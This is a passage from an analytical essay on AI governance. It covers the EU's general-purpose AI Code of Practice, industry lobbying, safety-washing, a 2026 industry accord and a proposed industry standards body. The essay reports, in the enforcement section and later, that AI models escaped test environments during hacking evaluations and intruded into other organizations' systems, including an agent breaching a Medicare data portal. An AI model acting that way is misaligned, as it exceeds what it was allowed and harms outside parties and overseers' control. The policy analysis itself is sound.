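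The drafters' legal reason was that the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model does not have to be advanced to discriminate against job applicants. The drafters also thought other EU laws dealt better with such harms.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organization CDT, disputed both points. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, whose makers may be unable to fix a problem in the underlying model. CDT also cited research in which larger models processed African American English better but could show more prejudice against its speakers. If so, some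 discrimination gets worse as models become more capable. The Act's recitals also list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models, so the drafters' reading was narrower than it had to be.

Under the final text, companies looking for systemic risks must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could consider discrimination, decide it fails this test, and go no further, though it would have to keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office.

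*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that the four compulsory risks hardly mention fundamental rights. The human rights group WITNESS was more positive. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomed a more balanced text than the earlier drafts but remained concerned that the private sector's interests had come first.

### Did access cause the weakening?

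The best evidence of influence is that Google's and Microsoft's papers shared identical wording and the change they wanted followed. But the companies sent those papers to national governments, which they could have done without any special workshops. The evidence that they changed the text therefore concerns a different channel from the evidence that they had privileged access to the drafters.

There are also other explanations. The second draft already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" as a consideration in choosing risks, so the drafters did not invent their legal argument after the companies complained. The Commission was also trying to make Europe more competitive. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticized the Code, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that it would not create "any extra burden." Her promise could be a result of lobbying,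 though the US government was also criticizing EU rules at the time.

The companies did not fully get their way on outside evaluation. A nonprofit representative told the investigators that the industry had resisted it, yet CDT found that the third draft strengthened the requirement. In the final text, a company can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole, but the rule is still stricter than requiring no outside testing.

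Lobbying probably contributed to the change on discrimination. The workshops are less likely to have been decisive, and the mixed record on other provisions does not fit the idea that companies dictated the text.

### Refusing to sign

Companies also had influence because the Commission wanted their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some EU officials had made signatures the measure of the Code's success, which let companies dilute it by threatening not to sign. The least willing company has a similar veto over a purely voluntary standard, but a company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the AI Act and show that its own methods satisfy it. Nemitz and Oueslati added that the Commission could make the Code official without signatures, perhaps in a stricter version.

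Meta refused to sign the Code anyway, as it had said it would in February 2025, months before the text was final. In July, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Google signed but warned that the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

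The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list also includes Cohere, whose framework came last in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, and Mistral AI, which at the time of that scoring had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. This is some evidence that a code backed by law can attract reluctant companies without lowering its requirements to match their existing promises. The evidence is weaker if their models are not advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, since signing would then require little of them. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

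*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, defended the Code, arguing that it clarified companies' legal duties and gave other governments a process to learn from. It also treated the signatures as a sign that companies complain about EU rules but mostly comply eventually. Even so, it called for a public report on the drafting, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying.

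### A voluntary code with law behind it

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, while California's limit for violating a framework is $1 million.

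These powers come from the Act, so the Commission can use them on Meta as well as on companies that signed the Code. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, may be the first to find out what this means in practice. In the summer of 2026, both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments during evaluations of their hacking ability and entered other organizations' systems without permission. The AI Office asked the companies for more information in October, according to the Chinese news item *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December, and the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,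 2026).

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Accord gives a public authority the power to demand such answers. The inquiries also suggest that companies' influence over the Code did not exempt them from the law. But the Commission has not yet shown that it can punish anyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in this case. Some argue that its exemption for research covers the tests. Companies that sign the Code, by contrast, agree to manage risks throughout a model's development. If those lawyers are right, the companies promised more than the Commission can enforce.

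Enforcement also requires staff who can challenge what companies tell them. When the Code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier developments, and that the office would struggle to hire experts at normal government salaries. A regulator that must rely on companies to explain their own models could be open to capture even if the rules are strict.

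## Safety-washing and the displacement of stricter rules

Regulators often have to rely on what AI companies tell them, and the public relies on it even more. This is why critics worry about safety-washing, in which a company looks safer than its conduct warrants.

A company is safety-washing when its conduct falls short of its safety claims, as a reasonable person would understand them. A weak pledge therefore isn't necessarily safety-washing. Suppose company D promises to have outsiders test its models once a year and does so. Company E promises monthly tests but carries out only six in a year. E does more testing, but only E has misled anyone. A company that advertises "independent testing" also misleads people if the testers had two days and never saw the final model, even though the claim is literally true.

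### The ethics scholars' version

Some AI ethics scholars think safety claims about frontier models mislead people even when companies keep their promises. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, made this argument in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), after the UK hosted the summit at Bletchley Park that November. It quoted Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron.

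The argument against certifying AI models comes from safety engineering. Companies train models to give more acceptable answers, but reliable software can still be unsafe, because harm depends on how people and other systems use it. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to vouch for them all. Certification would reassure people about the wrong thing and help companies keep the model's workings secret. AlgoSoc compared this to a US peanut company that retested contaminated products until it got a negative result. Nine people died of salmonella, although the industry had a certification system.

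The opinion piece also said that the real risks had nothing to do with the models' capabilities, which looks less plausible now. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Weaker models probably could not have done this. But Anthropic's four cases began when models reached the internet from test environments, so Dobbe was right that engineers have to examine the whole system, not just the model.

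Common tests can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' general capability scores with their results on safety benchmarks. On many benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Tests of dangerous abilities are less open to this, since more capable models usually appear more dangerous on them.

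### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The US has already tried a shared pledge. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were not binding and covered only future models more powerful than those then available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out.

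In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

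A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers could only score what was public and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives them little reason to trust the company.

OpenAI scored 83% for keeping its promises, and Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 33% for how demanding its promises were. The two scores concern different documents, but together they suggest that OpenAI's main problem was weak promises rather than broken ones. Many of the other companies may have had both problems.

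According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was careless, and it was also safety-washing if it was telling the public at the time that it took such warnings seriously.

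### What the Accord asks for

The Accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
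2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

News reports differ on whether the Accord requires these layers. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says that the document "mandates" them, whereas Mascellino reports that companies "should" establish them. "Should" alone would suggest a recommendation, but the signatories also say they are committed to carrying out the measures whether or not a law requires them. The Accord is therefore a promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it and no authority to enforce it.

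The bigger weakness is that the company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended," according to webindia123. If a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of hacking attempts and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even though 40% get through. The Accord also sets no capability thresholds and does not say when a company must hold back a model.

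The Accord also does not require a company to publish its audits, which go to the board committee. It promises that its four layers will give the public confidence, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found. The Accord is most open to the charge of safety-washing here, because a company could meet every commitment and still leave people believing that an outsider had judged its models safe.

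A false claim about the audits might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, although Duball notes that President Trump left the FTC off a list of agencies that could deal with problems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because SB 53 prohibits this kind of safety-washing, some promises in the Accord may be easier to enforce than the Accord suggests.

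Critics mostly objected to the lack of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics," as Duball reports. Pascal's point is that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other and the public bears the harm. An auditor's report to the board does not change the race or who bears the harm.

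When companies made the 2023 commitments, Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Associated Press that closed-door talks with companies were not enough. She said wider public debate would raise issues on which companies would never volunteer to act because their business models were at stake.

The libertarian Cato Institute was more favorable about the Accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step," but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. The voluntary promise of an outside auditor is an improvement over having none, and it goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require one.

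### SAFA and the regulator it copies

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could fill some of these gaps. According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should meet their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. An accredited auditor working to a common standard could judge whether a control is good enough, as well as whether it works as designed. But the companies writing the standard would be among the first it covered.

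The founders had wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. In late September, the working group was still discussing possible leaders and whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to do enough.

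SAFA's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC, which approves its rules | None |
| Who has to join | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody; membership rules undecided |
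| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

The supervision gives FINRA most of its power. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, while an AI company that leaves SAFA could keep selling its models. But supervision isn't enough by itself. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history.

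In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the US once the process had proved itself. SAFA, as reported, includes the voluntary stage but could not make testing compulsory without the government.

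The Council on Foreign Relations article also recommends that no money from AI companies pay for defining "safe" and "tested," though the companies could pay for shared testing tools. It cites credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated, and they lost the public's trust when the ratings proved wrong.

Government control has drawbacks too. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Gadinis notes that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June. A regulator might therefore go easy on the president's allies or punish critics. Gadinis prefers a private standard with independent auditors, as in accounting.

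Gadinis's history of accounting also supports the critics. For a quarter of a century, the accounting profession ran the body that wrote international accounting standards. That body became independent of the industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. SAFA could become independent in the same way, but only if a public authority had something SAFA wanted and was willing to withhold it.

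### Can a pledge stop a law?

Critics also fear that an industry standard will crowd out stricter laws, other approaches or smaller firms. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained how this can happen to laws. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that the law would no longer be worth the effort.

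Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 6, leaving a gain of 4. If companies pledge protections worth 5, the law would add only 5, which is less than the campaign would cost. Nobody campaigns, and the public gets 5 instead of 4. If the pledge looks worth 5 but is really worth 1, the public still doesn't campaign and gets 1 instead of 4. The pledge displaces the law in both cases, but the public is worse off only when the pledge is misleading.

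The economists also found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states with more members of conservation groups, where companies had more reason to fear new rules. If AI companies behave similarly, their pledges will be weakest when they don't expect a law.

On the day of the Accord, the Senate blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. Critics can point to this as a case of an industry standard displacing stricter rules, but the timing doesn't show that the Accord caused it. Trump had already posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Duball describes Congress as being at an impasse, so the bill would probably have failed anyway.

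Stricter rules that the Accord could displace were at least under discussion. Gadinis reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, wanted an office that could block a model's release, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new agency was in place. The Accord gave opponents of such plans a new argument. Trump's adviser David Sacks said afterward that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks regarded the job as done. On the evidence so far, the Accord is more a result of the lack of a federal law than a cause of it, though the Accord may help delay one.

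Federal activity also continued. Within days, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the new group would include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. But a group of officials is no substitute for legal duties on companies.

In other cases, binding rules have followed voluntary ones. Three months after the first companies made their 2023 commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025, which shows how easily a rule can disappear if Congress hasn't passed it.

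In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. A year later, he signed SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

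SB 53 made companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, so the frameworks did not prevent a law. But they may have made it easier to settle for a weaker one, because legislators could require what companies were already doing. Gadinis sees this pattern as a strength and says the EU's AI Act also copied how companies governed themselves. Legislators save time by copying company practices, but the resulting law has the same gaps.

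Australia published a voluntary AI safety standard in 2024 and proposed similar mandatory rules, but shelved the mandatory version in December 2025. In late 2026, news that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal prompted the government to start planning a law again. The voluntary standard gave it a draft to work from.

### Too weak and too expensive

Some critics say industry standards are too lax, while others say they shut out small companies. Both can be right, because a rule can be expensive to follow and still add little safety. Suppose an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee cost $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 25% for one with $20 million. If the auditor checks only that weak controls work as intended, the small company bears a large expense that does little to improve safety.

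A standard can also exclude companies through what it requires. Many safeguards depend on the developer monitoring users and cutting them off, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-source model. A rule requiring such monitoring would rule out open models but add no new burden for closed developers. The rule might still be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after release, but the companies that sell closed models shouldn't be the only ones deciding.

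Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SAFA would not initially evaluate Meta or many open-source developers, according to 李, but could do so once their models became capable enough. By then, SAFA's founders would have written the rules. The burden on rivals is still only predicted, and it will be modest as long as companies can ignore SAFA. It would be much larger under a version of Hassabis's plan that made participation compulsory.

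### Whose concerns count

An industry standard may also crowd out other goals for AI policy. AlgoSoc complained that the guest list at Bletchley left out groups that AI systems were already harming. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

Secrecy makes this worse, because people can't object to a rule, or notice what it omits, if they haven't seen it. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models, but the government did not publish the framework for it. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask him to release it.

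So far, though, attention to catastrophic risk has not stopped states from legislating on other harms. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, which are closer to the ethics scholars' concerns. At the federal level, it is harder to argue that frontier safety laws have displaced others, because Congress has agreed on few laws of either kind.

### The companies' calls for law

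The companies reply that they have also asked for legislation. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. Amodei called it only "a start," according to Basu, and Zuckerberg used the same words.

General calls for regulation commit a company to little, so its response to a particular bill is better evidence of whether it supports regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should handle the issue. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53.

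Amodei called for slower frontier development in September 2026, before the Accord, and proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals go much further than the Accord. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Someone who wanted the Accord to replace regulation would have little reason to propose this, unless they expected the proposals to fail or to hurt rivals more than their own company. Sacks suspected self-interest and called the plan "regulatory capture," the same charge critics of self-regulation make against the companies.
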